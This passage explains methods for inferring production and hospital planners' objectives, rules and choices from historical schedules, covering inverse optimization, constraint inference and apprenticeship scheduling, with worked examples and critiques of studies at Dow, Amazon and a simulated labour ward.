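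A hospital that already suspects the alternation rule is also better off drawing the three-node machine and fitting its penalties. Searching for a machine makes sense when the staff can list the events that might matter but can't say how the planner combines them, and the combination is simple enough to fit in a few nodes.

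## Inferring weights and rules when the constraints are known

*Inverse optimization* treats a whole plan as a single decision, so it doesn't need a clock or reward machine to make each decision depend on earlier ones. It infers the unknown objective, or constraints, of an optimization problem from solutions that people chose. The field began in the early 1990s with methods for finding costs that made one observed decision exactly optimal. Newer methods use many decisions and allow for imperfect ones, and researchers have applied them to radiotherapy plans, electricity use and investment portfolios. Production schedules suit these methods well because a plant's physical limits and business rules are usually much better known than its planners' objectives.

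### One plan, one decision

Every part of the plan becomes a variable. In the workshop with the varnish, let $f_A$ be the hour at which job A finishes and $s_B$ the hour at which job B starts. The two-hour wait is then a single inequality, $s_B \ge f_A + 2$, and a deadline is another. Expressing the wait requires no clock, because the plan contains both hours at once.

With one extra variable, we can express the preference in the Kim and Lee roster, which no reward per shift can capture. Let $k_1$ be 1 if Kim works on Monday and 0 if Lee does, and let $k_2$ be the same for Tuesday. Let $r$ be a variable with $r \ge k_1 + k_2 - 1$ and $r \ge 1 - k_1 - k_2$. If the same nurse works both nights, $r$ must be at least 1, and otherwise it can be 0. A penalty on $r$ therefore penalizes exactly the two unfair rosters. A penalty on the larger of lateness and overtime works the same way, using a variable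 that must be at least as large as each.

If all the costs and constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers, the planning problem is a *mixed-integer linear program*, for which good commercial solvers exist. This formulation doesn't require a Markov state, but earlier events that affect the plan, such as last month's delays, must still be included as inputs. The model also treats the plan as fixed once made, so it leaves out how the planner would react to a cancellation on the day.

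### How far the chosen plan is from the cheapest

Suppose a planner has three feasible plans for next month. Each leads to some shortage of stock and some deviation from the usual length of a production cycle, and she chooses P. Put a weight $w$ on shortage and $1-w$ on deviation:

| Plan | Shortage | Cycle deviation | Cost at w = 0.4 | Cost at w = 0.6 | Cost at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
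| P (chosen) | 2 | 5 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Q | 6 | 1 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| R | 1 | 9 | 5.8 | 4.2 | 1.8 |

In general, P costs $5-3w$, Q costs $1+5w$ and R costs $9-8w$. P costs no more than Q if $w$ is at least 0.5, and no more than R if $w$ is at most 0.8. Every weight from 0.5 to 0.8 explains her choice equally well, but the best plan next month may depend on which of these weights is used.

For weights outside the range, the *suboptimality loss* measures how badly they fit. It is the cost of the observed plan minus the cost of the best feasible plan:

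$$\Delta_i(\theta) = c(\theta)^\top x_i - \min_{x \in F_i} c(\theta)^\top x$$

Here $x_i$ is the plan she chose on occasion $i$, written as a list of numbers, $F_i$ is the set of feasible plans, and $c(\theta)$ gives the cost of each number under the weights θ. At $w = 0.4$ the best plan is Q, and the loss is 3.8 − 3.0 = 0.8. At $w = 0.9$ the best plan is R, and the loss is 0.5.

Finding weights whose best plan resembles the one she chose is much harder than minimizing the suboptimality loss, because a computer must solve for the best plan each time it judges a set of weights. When some variables must be whole numbers, the usual shortcuts for replacing this inner optimization problem with equations don't apply. However, a low suboptimality loss does not guarantee a similar plan. At $w = 0.5$ the loss is zero, but P and Q tie at 3.5, so software with this weight could return Q, which has three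 times the shortage.

### Finding the weights

To minimize the loss, one could write a condition for every feasible plan, requiring the chosen plan's objective value to exceed that plan's by at most $\epsilon_i$, and then minimize the sum of the $\epsilon_i$. A real schedule has far too many feasible plans for this, so the *cutting-plane* method adds conditions only as they turn out to matter.

Suppose the computer starts at $w = 0.4$. It solves the planning problem with this weight, finds that Q has a lower objective value than P, and adds the condition for Q, $\epsilon \ge 4 - 8w$. Any weight of 0.5 or more now appears to have zero loss, so suppose it tries 0.9 next. R now has a lower objective value than P, and the computer adds $\epsilon \ge 5w - 4$. The weights that remain at zero loss run from 0.5 to 0.8. No plan has a lower objective value than P at any of these weights, so the search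 stops after the computer tries one of them. Choosing the weights is a linear program, which is easy to solve, but the computer must also solve the planning problem once for every historical plan in every round, which is slow.

Without further restrictions, the best weights are always zero, because every plan then scores zero, just as a reward of zero explains any behaviour in IRL. Smaller weights also reduce the loss, since halving every weight halves it. The modeller therefore has to rule out zero weights. In the example, the two weights must add up to 1. A weighted sum has the same limits here as in IRL.

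### Eight products at Dow

In *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a Dow Chemical Company plant. They believe this is the first attempt to infer planners' objectives from real production-planning data by inverse optimization.

The plant makes eight products on one production unit, always in the same order. A run of one product is a *campaign*, and a pass through all eight is a *cycle*. A higher-level plan fixes the order, so the planners mainly decide how long each campaign lasts. The constraints require stock to rise with production, fall with demand, and stay between limits. Stock can be negative, which means customers are waiting. The unit can make only one product at a time. Other constraints limit the length of campaigns, the length and number of cycles, and the gap between consecutive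 campaigns. Just recording which product is running in each of a plan's 200 periods takes 1,600 yes-or-no variables.

For the objective, the team first interviewed a Dow planner. It was fairly easy to list what planners might care about, but not how much each item mattered. They settled on seven cost terms:

- the cost of holding stock
- stock below the desired range at the start of a campaign
- stock above it at the start
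- stock below the desired range at the end of a campaign
- stock above it at the end
- cycles outside the desired range of lengths
- gaps in production

The team left out some business-specific objectives because they were confidential. They also rescaled the terms so that no term would dominate just because its values were large.

Dow supplied 70 historical plans. The researchers fitted the weights to 50 and tested them on the other 20, repeating this with five random splits. Several planners had written the plans, but the researchers treated them as one person. The planners revised their plans regularly and carried out only the first few periods of each, so the records show what they intended, which is arguably better evidence of their objectives than what happened.

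Dixit and colleagues measured the error as the typical difference between predicted and actual stock levels. With only the holding cost, the model predicted much lower stock than the planners kept. Adding the four penalties on stock levels reduced the error, and adding cycle lengths and gaps reduced it again. The errors appear only in charts, so the exact reductions are hard to determine.

### What the planner said about the weights

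The team turned the seven weights into statements about how planners think and put them to an expert planner:

| Pattern in the weights | Planner's response |
|---|---|
| Holding cost has a weight of zero | True: planners never calculate it and go by the desired stock ranges |
| Low stock weighs far more than high stock | True: missing a sale is worse than storing too much |
| Low stock weighs more at the end of a campaign than at the start | False: both matter, and the start matters more if anything |
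| Cycle length has a large weight | True: regular cycles keep stock down and hedge against uncertain demand |
| Gaps have a large weight | True: planners try to run the plant without stopping |
| Gaps weigh less than low stock, so planners trade one against the other | False: planners hardly ever leave a gap on purpose |

The weight on holding cost is zero because the model's desired ranges already discourage large stocks, and adding a holding cost does not improve the fit. The zero weight therefore does not show that storage is free.

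The mistake about gaps arose because a few of the recorded plans contained them, mostly short ones, for reasons that nobody could reconstruct. A very large weight on gaps would have made those plans score very badly, so the fit produced a moderate weight, which implied a trade-off that the planners do not make.

The predictions were worse for later periods. The planner explained that only the first few periods have actual orders, and it isn't worth perfecting the rest of a plan that will change. The team therefore divided the 200 periods into four blocks and gave each its own weights. Across the blocks, the weight on low stock at the start of a campaign fell and the weight on cycle length rose. The planner confirmed both trends, saying that planners concentrate on filling the orders they have in the early periods, and that regular cycles matter more once demand is only a forecast. The new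 weights also put the start of a campaign ahead of the end, as the planner had said. The earlier model had ranked them the other way round from the same plans, and without the planner it would have been hard to know which model to believe.

Letting the weights differ by product as well reduced the error further. Seven terms, four blocks and eight products allow up to 224 weights, which is a lot to infer from 50 plans. The planner agreed that some products get more attention than others, but Dow did not reveal whether the weights had identified the right ones. Dixit and colleagues caution that a heavy weight on running short of a product might mean only that its demand forecasts are usually too low. Computing time grew from about 50 minutes for seven weights to nearly 17 hours for the largest model.

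The planner called nine of the eleven statements true. This is encouraging, but several of the nine would be true of almost any plant, and the cost terms had already come from an interview with a planner. The two rejections are more informative because both statements came from comparing two positive weights, which is necessary for learning how planners trade one goal against another.

### Adding rules to the costs

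Planners also follow rules of thumb, which they break when there is a good enough reason. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, extended the method to infer these together with the costs. Their planner minimizes

$$\text{cost} - \sum_r d_r z_r, \qquad z_r = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the plan keeps rule } r,$$

where $d_r$ is the reward for keeping rule $r$. A large reward means that the planner rarely breaks the rule, and a reward of zero means that it plays no part. The modeller writes each rule as a logical statement and converts it into inequalities. For example, "if unit B runs, then D or E must run" becomes $y_B \le y_D + y_E$, where each $y$ is 1 if that unit runs and 0 if it doesn't.

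The first of three case studies used simulated rosters for five workers and ten time periods. The simulated planner kept one worker off the later periods unless the day needed more than 25 assignments. The learner allowed for some workers having this preference, but had to infer which ones and where the cut-off was. It recovered the general pattern, though not the exact values. As with P and Q, different plans could have almost the same score. The observed rosters scored only 0.11% worse than the best rosters under the learned weights, but the predicted rosters differed from the actual ones by 5.54%.

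In the second study, a simulated planner assigned 15 products to three factories to maximize total return, with no more than five products at any factory. Holani and colleagues gave the learner three possible objectives and a list of candidate rules for each factory ("at most one product", "at most two products" and so on). After 500 plans, the relative error on new plans was below 0.005. The learned weight on total return was 48.80, the weights on the other two objectives were each 1.00, and the limit of five had a strong effect at all three factories.

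Without the rules, all three weights came out at 1.00 and the predictions were poor when the limit was tight. Holani and colleagues rightly take the equal weights as a sign of a badly misspecified model. But the two unimportant weights were also exactly 1.00 in the good fit, so 1 was probably the lowest value the program allowed. If so, the weights were equal because of how the program ruled out zero, and they are not evidence about the planner.

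The third study used real delivery routes from a public Amazon data set, 6,112 for training and 3,072 for testing. Drivers tend to finish one zone before starting the next and to visit related zones together, rather than simply taking the fastest route. Each zone has a code such as P-12.3C, so the team tried rules that reward a driver for moving between zones whose codes share certain parts. They kept two rules, one grouping zones whose codes share everything except the digit after the point, and the other grouping zones whose codes share only the first letter and number.

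Amazon's score measures how far a predicted route is from the driver's route, with zero for a perfect match:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Distances between zones only | 0.0633 |
| Distances and two rules | 0.0573 |
| Learned costs for each pair of zones, no rules | 0.0571 |
| Learned costs and two rules | 0.0533 |

Adding the rules to learned costs improved the score by 6.7%. Two rules alone did about as well as learning a separate cost for every pair of zones. A third level of grouping made the score slightly worse.

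The rules help by giving sensible costs to the many pairs of zones that drivers seldom travelled between in the data. They don't let the model express anything new here, because a table of costs for every pair could include the same rewards. Without the rules, the predicted routes crossed between the larger groups of zones 24% to 32% more often than the real ones. With them, the number of crossings was within about 4% of the real number.

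### When the planner could have done better

The suboptimality loss allows for imperfect plans, but they still affect the estimated weights. Suppose the planner's true weight on shortage is 0.7. One month she has the same options as before and carelessly picks plan S, which has a shortage of 4 and a deviation of 5. P has the same deviation and half the shortage. For shortage weights $w$ between 0.5 and 0.8, the loss is now $2w$, so the best fit is 0.5. This one slip moves the estimate to the bottom of the range, even if she chose P in all the other months, and makes her seem to care less about shortage than she does.

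*Outperformance Inverse Optimization* (Kitaoka, 2026) calls these compromise weights and proposes a different loss to avoid them. This loss replaces the observed plan's cost with that of the lowest-cost feasible plan that is at least as good in every respect. For S, that plan is P, so the loss is zero for all weights from 0.5 to 0.8, as if she had chosen P.

Kitaoka compared the new loss with the old one using three search methods on each of five problems. The new loss did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. The clearest gain came on a packing problem in which the simulated person's choices were deliberately worsened versions of the best ones. With the simplest search method, the new loss found weights whose solutions matched or beat every one of the person's choices in 76% to 98% of trials, depending on problem size, compared with at most 16% for the old loss. On single-machine scheduling,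 the problem closest to the workshop, more than half of the trials were ties. The scores measure how far the software's solutions fell short of the person's, rather than how close the learned weights were to the true ones. The new loss is designed to reduce that shortfall.

Kitaoka also proves that the chance of failing to match or beat a new choice shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of observations. But for seven weights, bringing the bound on this chance down to 10% with 95% confidence takes about 1,860 plans, even if only two plans could be optimal on any occasion. With Dow's 50 training plans, the bound is above 100%, so it gives no guarantee.

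If the planner picks S over P, she may have made a mistake, or S may be better in some way that isn't on the list, such as sparing the night shift. The new loss always counts her choice as a mistake. This is reasonable if the aim is to produce better plans by agreed measures, but if the aim is to learn what she cares about, it discards the choices that could reveal a missing cost term.

### When nobody knows the constraints

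So far the learner has known which plans were possible. Suppose Q was not possible because a tank was full. Then R was the only alternative to P, and any weight from 0 to 0.8 is consistent with her choice. If the learner still treats Q as an option she rejected, she will seem more concerned about shortage than the evidence supports.

One response is to assume that the objective is known and infer the constraints. Ren, Mohajerin Esfahani and Georghiou (2025), in *Inverse Optimization via Learning Feasible Regions*, did this for a simulated power system with five regions, three power plants and five transmission lines. They gave the algorithm the costs, the demand and each plant's output in 100 situations, but not where the lines ran. It found a network that made every observed output optimal, but that network had four lines instead of five. The difference did not matter in those 100 situations,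 but it could in others, and the perfect fit would not reveal the error.

A second approach works within an MDP. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also take the reward as given. They use the maximum-entropy model of Ziebart and colleagues with one change, which is that forbidden plans have probability zero:

$$P(\xi) = \begin{cases} e^{\beta R(\xi)}/Z & \text{if plan } \xi \text{ breaks no constraint,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

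where $R(\xi)$ is the plan's total reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a planner has three equally good plans each week, one of which leaves the plant idle for a day, and in ten weeks she never picks that one. If all three are allowed, each has a probability of 1/3. If idling is forbidden, each of the other two has a probability of 1/2. The records are then $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, times as likely. The best constraint is the one that rules out the most behaviour the model expected but the records do not contain.

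Without limits, this search forbids everything that nobody happened to do. If the planner picked the first plan all ten times, the best explanation would be that the other two are forbidden. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one simple constraint at a time, on a state, an action or a feature, and stop when the next one improves the fit too little.

In one experiment, 16 volunteers walked across a room. The researchers first inferred a reward from people's paths across the empty floor, then put an obstacle in the middle and inferred the constraint from the new paths. The method located the obstacle but also marked three patches of floor outside it as constrained. A hospital could apply a similar method to rosters from before and after a new rule, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

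### Forbidden or only expensive

A hard constraint and a heavy penalty can leave almost identical records. In the earlier example of three equally good plans, if idling is allowed but carries a penalty of 5, and β = 1, the planner picks the idle plan in about one week in 300. There is a 79% chance that it never appears in 70 weeks of records, so its absence is only weak evidence for a ban over a penalty. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 in favour of a ban would take about 890 weeks, or 17 years, without an idle plan.

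An unusual week can distinguish a ban from a dislike much faster. Suppose demand collapses and idling is better than the other plans by 10 units before the penalty. A planner who only dislikes idling would choose it 99% of the time, so if she refuses, that one week favours a ban by about 75 to 1. A single idle day rules out a ban if the records are correct and she made the choice herself.

Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a hard constraint only if every demonstration respects it, so a single exception rules it out. Holani and colleagues similarly assume that every observed plan satisfies the constraints they treat as known. At Dow, a few unexplained gaps would have been enough to rule out "never leave a gap", although the planner described a similar rule.

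Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, learn penalties instead of bans. They start from a known reward and infer what has to be subtracted from it to explain the demonstrations. This copes with occasional violations and with actions whose results are uncertain. To compare penalties with hard constraints, they convert each penalty $p$ into a probability that the action is forbidden,

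$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(p-\sigma)/\sigma}},$$

where σ measures how much rewards vary in the environment. On the grid that Scobee and Sastry had used, treating anything above 0.6 as forbidden gave fewer false constraints when demonstrations were scarce, and about as many when they were plentiful.

However, the formula measures the size of a penalty, not the strength of the evidence for a ban. An action with no penalty gets a probability of 27% regardless of how much data there is. A rule that the planner would never break gets the same probability as one she would break for a large enough saving if their estimated penalties are equal.

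*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning*, which Malik and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a budget. As Glazier and colleagues describe the framework, each step can have a cost, and the total over a plan must not exceed a limit. A limit of zero gives a hard constraint. With a higher limit, a ward could allow at most two short-notice changes a month. Unlike a penalty, this limit does not discourage the first two changes, but it rules out a third. A planner who makes two changes in most months and never three may be working to a budget, whereas a fixed penalty would lead to a third change whenever the benefit was large enough.

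### What someone still has to list

In all the inverse optimization studies with unknown costs, people chose the terms before the computer estimated the weights. At Dow, five of the seven terms also depended on ranges that people had set (four for desired stock levels and one for the desired cycle length), so an outdated range would have distorted the weights.

People also supplied the candidate rules. The simulated factories had a limit of five products, and "at most five products" was one of the candidates. If the planner had instead refused to make two particular products at the same factory, no weighting of the candidates could have expressed that rule, and fitting would probably have selected the closest limit. For the Amazon routes, the candidates came from zone codes that already grouped neighbouring areas. A company without such codes would have had to create the groups itself.

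A missing term can go unnoticed because the other weights can compensate for it. Suppose Dow's planners keep extra stock of one product for an important customer, and this is among the confidential objectives that Dixit and colleagues left out. The fitted model can still predict the extra stock by weighting shortages of that product more heavily. If the customer leaves, the planners will let the stock fall, but software using the learned weights will keep building it up.

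## Learning the planner's choices without an objective

The methods described so far all produce a reward function or a set of weights. *Apprenticeship scheduling*, which Gombolay and colleagues prefer to IRL, only predicts which task an expert would start next.

### Learning from the jobs she passed over

The method treats each moment in an old schedule as a choice between tasks, and describes each task by a list of features. Suppose a planner has three jobs waiting and starts job A, which is due in 2 hours and takes 1 hour. Job B is due in 5 hours and takes 2, and job C is due in 3 hours and takes 4.

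The software subtracts the features of each job she passed over from the features of A. This gives two positive examples, which show what a preferred job looks like next to a rejected one. Subtracting the other way round gives two negative examples:

| Comparison | Share of machines idle | Difference in hours to deadline | Difference in duration | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 0.5 | −3 | −1 | 1 |
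| A minus C | 0.5 | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| B minus A | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| C minus A | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

No example compares B with C, because her choice of A gives no information about which of those two she would have put first.

The share of idle machines is a *context feature*, which is the same for every job. Subtracting one job's value from another's would always give zero, so the software adds the feature to each example unchanged. A weighted sum can't use it, because each value appears in equal numbers of positive and negative examples. A decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no tests) can use it, for instance to compare deadlines when many machines are idle and durations when few are.

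A classifier trained on these examples estimates $f(i,j)$, the probability that the planner would choose task $i$ over task $j$. The software then picks the task with the highest total over all the others:

$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\max_i \sum_{j \ne i} f(i,j)$$

Adding up the pairwise probabilities can make the software start one job even though it predicts that the planner would prefer another. Suppose A has a probability of 0.6 of being preferred to B and 0.5 of being preferred to C, while B has a probability of 0.9 of being preferred to C. A's total is 1.1 and B's is 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, so the software starts B. The classifier can also predict that the planner prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible if each job has a single value. Gombolay and colleagues point out both problems and suggest constraints that would prevent them, but did not measure how often the problems happen.

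The planner sometimes starts nothing, so a separate classifier learns whether to start a task or wait. Its inputs are the context features and the features of one task. Moments when the planner started a task are positive examples, and moments when she started none are negative ones. To build a new schedule, the software goes through the day step by step. For each free worker or machine, it finds the highest-priority task and uses the classifier to decide whether to start it.

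With 20 tasks, each decision takes at most 380 comparisons, whereas an MDP would have over a million states. Software trained on 20 tasks can also schedule 50, because it compares only two tasks at a time. But both classifiers use only the current features, so any history that matters, such as how long the varnish has been drying, has to be included as a feature.

### A simulated expert with three rules

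Gombolay and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated expert, so they knew the right answer for every choice. Two workers had to complete 20 tasks on a grid, with waits, deadlines and shared equipment. If the workers moved slowly, the expert favoured nearby tasks. If they moved quickly but many tasks needed the same equipment, it favoured tasks that needed the equipment most in demand, with some allowance for deadlines. Otherwise it chose the task with the earliest deadline.

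A decision tree did best of the five kinds of classifier tested. It chose the correct task at the correct time in 95% of cases, and was right 96% of the time about when to start nothing. After some tuning, five perfect schedules were enough for it to average at least 90% on both measures, as were 15 schedules in which the expert made a random wrong choice 20% of the time.

The features included everything the expert's rules depended on, such as the workers' speed and the competition for equipment. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover rules from few schedules when someone has supplied the right features. At 95% accuracy per choice, all 20 choices in a schedule would match the expert's only about 36% of the time if the errors were independent, although many of the differences might be harmless.

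### Defending a ship

The next test used a training game in which players launch decoys to protect a ship from missiles. Thirty-five people, ranging from generally knowledgeable to professionally experienced, played 311 games across 45 attack scenarios. In 16 of the scenarios, at least one player saved the ship from every missile. The researchers trained a decision tree on successful games from 15 of these scenarios, had it play the remaining one, and repeated this for each of the 16.

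The software scored 87,540 points on average, compared with 74,728 for the human players. Stopping a missile earns 10,000 points, and being hit loses 5,000. The software beat the players' mean score in 12 scenarios and scored below it in 4.

Gombolay and colleagues report a p-value below 0.011 for this result, but that is the probability of winning at least 13 of 16 scenarios if both sides were equally good. The probability of winning at least 12 is 0.038, which is still below the usual 5% threshold but is much weaker evidence.

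The comparison also favours the software because it learned only from perfect games, while the players' averages include bad games. The software therefore beat the average player by copying successful games, but the experiment doesn't show that it plays better than the people it copied. The features also contained much of the necessary expertise, since they indicated whether each decoy would distract each missile, lure it into the ship or have no effect.

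### Advice on a labour ward

On a labour ward, a *resource nurse* assigns each patient a room and a nurse, and can delay a planned caesarean if the ward is too busy. In a 2015 thesis proposal for this project, Gombolay and colleagues calculated that ten nurses and twenty rooms allow up to about 1.6 × 10⁶³ combinations at a single moment.

Gombolay and colleagues worked with a Boston hospital to build a simulation of such a ward. Seven expert resource nurses played it for two and a half hours in total, covering 60 simulated hours and making more than 3,013 decisions. The software learned from these decisions and then advised 15 other nurses in the same simulation. Whenever a patient arrived, it recommended a ward, a bed and a nurse, and players could accept the advice or decide for themselves.

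Each nurse played once with good advice, which was the option with the highest priority, and once with bad advice, which was the option with the lowest. Some of the bad advice was impossible to follow, such as putting a patient in an occupied bed. The researchers limited the rest to possible options, to check that the software had learned more than which options were possible.

The nurses accepted 114 of 129 good recommendations and rejected 112 of 127 bad ones, or 88% of each, so they were clearly not accepting recommendations indiscriminately. But the bad recommendations were the worst the software could find, which are much easier to reject than the second-best option. A nurse who accepted a recommendation also only judged it good enough, and might have picked a different bed without it.

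Some nurses rejected good advice because only one room on the ward had cardiac monitoring equipment. The software had no feature for this equipment, so its recommendations were sometimes poor for patients with heart conditions. The researchers had spent a year developing the simulation in workshops with nurses, doctors and medical students, but they learned about the equipment from the nurses only after they had begun the test.

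Gombolay and colleagues rely on experts to name the features, citing research suggesting that experts are good at describing what they consider but find it harder to explain how they combine it. The cardiac room is a failure at naming features, which experts are supposed to do well. A nurse may use such a fact every week without thinking of it as a factor in her decisions. IRL and inverse optimization also depend on a list of features, but the software Gombolay and colleagues describe makes a specific recommendation, and a nurse who rejects it can say what is wrong with it. A slightly wrong weight in a reward function is much harder for her to notice.

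### Giving an exact solver a head start

Imitation alone doesn't guarantee a good schedule, so in 2017 Gombolay and colleagues combined it with an exact solver in a system called COVAS (Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling). The solver uses *branch and bound*, which splits the possible schedules into groups and calculates a bound for each group, a score that none of its schedules can beat. Lower scores are better. If a group's bound is 13, the solver can discard the group when it already has a schedule that scores 12, but has to search it when its best schedule so far scores 20. COVAS uses imitation to build the first schedule, so that the solver can discard more groups from the start.

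COVAS checks each choice before making it, for instance to avoid launching a decoy that would draw a missile into the ship. If the choice fails the check, COVAS tries the next best one. It may still leave some tasks unfinished, but the solver treats tasks as optional and adds a penalty for each missing one, so it can start from an incomplete schedule.

In the missile game, COVAS was 6.7 times faster on average than the solver alone at finding the best solution, and 3.1 times faster at finding one better than the human expert's. After training on an attack by 10 missiles, it was 4.6 times faster than the solver alone against 10 missiles, 7.9 times faster against 15 and 9.5 times faster against 20.

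Gombolay and colleagues later tested how good a starting schedule has to be by adding deliberate errors to the ones for the simulated workers. How much worse the errors made the schedule mattered more than how many there were. When deadlines and waits were the main difficulty, a starting schedule saved time only if it was at most 12% to 14% worse than the best schedule. When travel was the main difficulty, the limit was between 34% and 88%, depending on the type of error.

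The researchers, however, wrote the solver's objective by hand rather than learning it from the experts. It is the cost of the decoys minus bonuses for diverting missiles and for the time missiles spend following decoys, with weights the researchers fixed in advance. If the solver runs to the end, it returns a schedule that is optimal for this formula, no matter whose choices it started from. Anything else the experts cared about can affect how long the solver runs, or which schedule it returns when several score almost the same, but it can't change the objective the solver optimizes.

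This is a problem if the formula is worse than the expert's judgment. The 2015 proposal by Gombolay and colleagues cites a study of aircraft carrier decks in which naval personnel's rules of thumb outperformed a mathematical program, which lacked constraints and information about uncertainty that the personnel had learned on the job. Starting such a program from their schedules would speed it up without correcting its answer. A hospital could instead infer the weights by inverse optimization and use imitation to speed up the solver, so that both the objective and the starting schedule would come from its own planner.

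### Asking people what they prefer

Another way to get an objective is to ask people for it. Berry, Gervasio and colleagues (2011), in *PTIME*, describe a calendar assistant that handles meeting requests and learns its user's preferences. According to Gombolay and colleagues, the project used extensive questionnaires to ask people how they liked to arrange their schedules. The system turned the answers into an objective, and a solver then found the best time for each meeting. Gombolay and colleagues report that the system's eventual acceptance rate was only 60%.

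In *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests*, the developers Berry, Gervasio and colleagues elicit preferences from users only to set the model's initial values. In *Mixed-Initiative Issues for a Personalized Time Management Assistant*, Berry, Gervasio and colleagues argue that an assistant also has to adapt as its user's needs change. The 2011 article by Berry and colleagues likewise describes a system that learns "unobtrusively" over time.

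Their preference model, a *second-order Choquet integral*, is also more flexible than a weighted sum because it adds a term for each pair of criteria. It can represent the planner from earlier who minimizes the larger of lateness and overtime. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the difference between them, so for 6 and 10 it is 8 + 2 = 10.

The 60% for PTIME and the 88% on the labour ward are poor evidence that watching people works better than asking them, because PTIME used both methods. The tasks also differed, since PTIME's users were arranging meetings in working calendars, where a suggestion has to suit several people, and the nurses were playing a simulation in which a bad decision harmed nobody.

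### Planners who disagree

Pooling the decisions of several planners can produce a policy that none of them would follow. Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, give the example of drivers overtaking a slow car, where some pass on the left and others on the right, and the average is to drive straight into the car. Training a separate model for each planner avoids this, but leaves little data for each model, and each has to learn the shared rules again.

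The method trains one decision tree for all planners and adds a short list of numbers for each planner, called an *embedding*, to the tree's inputs. Training adjusts the tree and the embeddings together, so the tree can learn to prioritise deadlines for one planner and distances for another. A second model predicts each planner's embedding from the tree's choices, and training favours trees for which these predictions are accurate, to stop the tree from ignoring the embeddings. For a new planner, the software starts with the average embedding and adjusts it after each of her decisions, but doesn't change the tree.

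Yes-or-no tests are difficult to adjust in small steps, so each test outputs a probability during training. The researchers then convert the result into an ordinary decision tree by keeping only the most important feature in each test.

They compared the method with several others on simulated schedules, again with two workers and 20 tasks. Each simulated planner weighed deadlines, distances and the tasks' index numbers differently. The researchers also used a taxi task, in which a driver picks up passengers from a city or a village:

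| Method | Choices predicted, schedules | Choices predicted, taxi task |
|---|---|---|
| Tree with embeddings | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| The same tree after conversion | 99.7% | 77.7% |
| Gombolay and colleagues' pairwise tree | 45.5% | 75.9% |

The gain on the schedules is large. Two older methods were right only 5% of the time there, no better than picking one of the 20 tasks at random. The taxi results are less impressive. The converted tree, the version a manager could read, was less than two percentage points better than the tree without embeddings. The researchers call the taxi data real-world, but they generated the driving from 70 decision trees collected from people.

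Another weakness of imitation is that one mistake can lead to a situation the expert never faced, where the software has no examples to follow. Paleja and colleagues addressed this with DAgger, an established method that lets the software build its own schedules and then collects the expert's choice for each situation it reaches. Software that first learned from 150 recorded schedules and then went through 500 rounds of DAgger did 29% better at completing schedules than software that went through 650 rounds without learning from recorded schedules first. A hospital could do something similar while its planner still works there.

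In a small study, twenty university students worked out a tree's decisions faster and more accurately than a neural network's. Using a tree therefore makes it easier to check what the software will do. But knowing that two planners have different embeddings isn't enough to tell whether they have different objectives or pursue the same one in different ways.

### Choices without reasons

The planner who started job A finishes it an hour later. B is now due in 4 hours and takes 2 hours, while C is due in 2 hours and takes 4, so C will be late whatever she does. If she starts B, only C is late, by 4 hours. If she starts C, each job is 2 hours late, so the total lateness is 4 hours either way.

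She starts job C, and from this the software learns to prioritize an earlier deadline over a shorter duration. It doesn't learn whether she wants to keep the longest delay short or just works through jobs in order of their deadlines, but that distinction doesn't matter while the workshop stays the same.

It is tempting to read an objective from the classifier anyway. If the classifier is a logistic regression on feature differences, the probability that she chooses job $i$ over job $j$ is

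$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (x_i - x_j)}},$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the jobs' features and $w$ is a list of weights. This is the softmax choice model with two options, so the weights look like those of a reward function. A negative weight on duration would then seem to mean that she dislikes long jobs. But the weights describe the value of starting a job now, including everything that follows from it, so they combine what she wants with what she expects to happen. Starting the shortest job first also minimizes the total time that customers wait. A planner who cares only about waiting would therefore have the same negative weight on duration, even if she has nothing against long jobs.

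Imitation can still adapt to changes that appear in the features. In the first workshop example, software that copied the planner's usual choice in each state kept starting C after new tooling cut job A from 4 hours to 2. But a pairwise classifier uses the differences between jobs, and the new tooling changes C's deadline and duration minus A's from (2, −3) to (2, −1), so its prediction can change. Whether it changes correctly depends on whether the records include choices between jobs this close in length.

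If a ward wants next year's schedules to resemble last year's, and its patients and rules stay much the same, imitation is probably the better choice. It takes less work than inferring an objective and doesn't rely on weights that the data may not determine. Gombolay and colleagues regard learned choices as a complement to learned goals, with the goals defining a good schedule and the choices guiding the search for one.

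Imitation has more trouble when the goals themselves change. Suppose the workshop's customers negotiate a fixed fee for every late job. A manager with a reward function could add the fee as a penalty and compute new schedules, which would start B after A. The imitating software has no penalty to change, so it will keep starting C until someone retrains it on schedules made under the new contracts, and the planner who would make those schedules may have retired by then.

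## Allowing for the planner's mistakes and habits

Software that infers a planner's objective, unlike software that only imitates her, needs an account of why she chooses as she does, because her choices depend on how she plans as well as on what she wants. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a complete account would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. People therefore use a simple one, usually assuming that the planner considers everything that follows from each option and, apart from random slips, picks the best.

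Planners don't fit this assumption well. They use rules of thumb, such as always starting the job with the earliest deadline. They also look only a little way ahead and re-plan often, as Dow's planners did, so a recorded plan may include choices that nobody meant to carry out.

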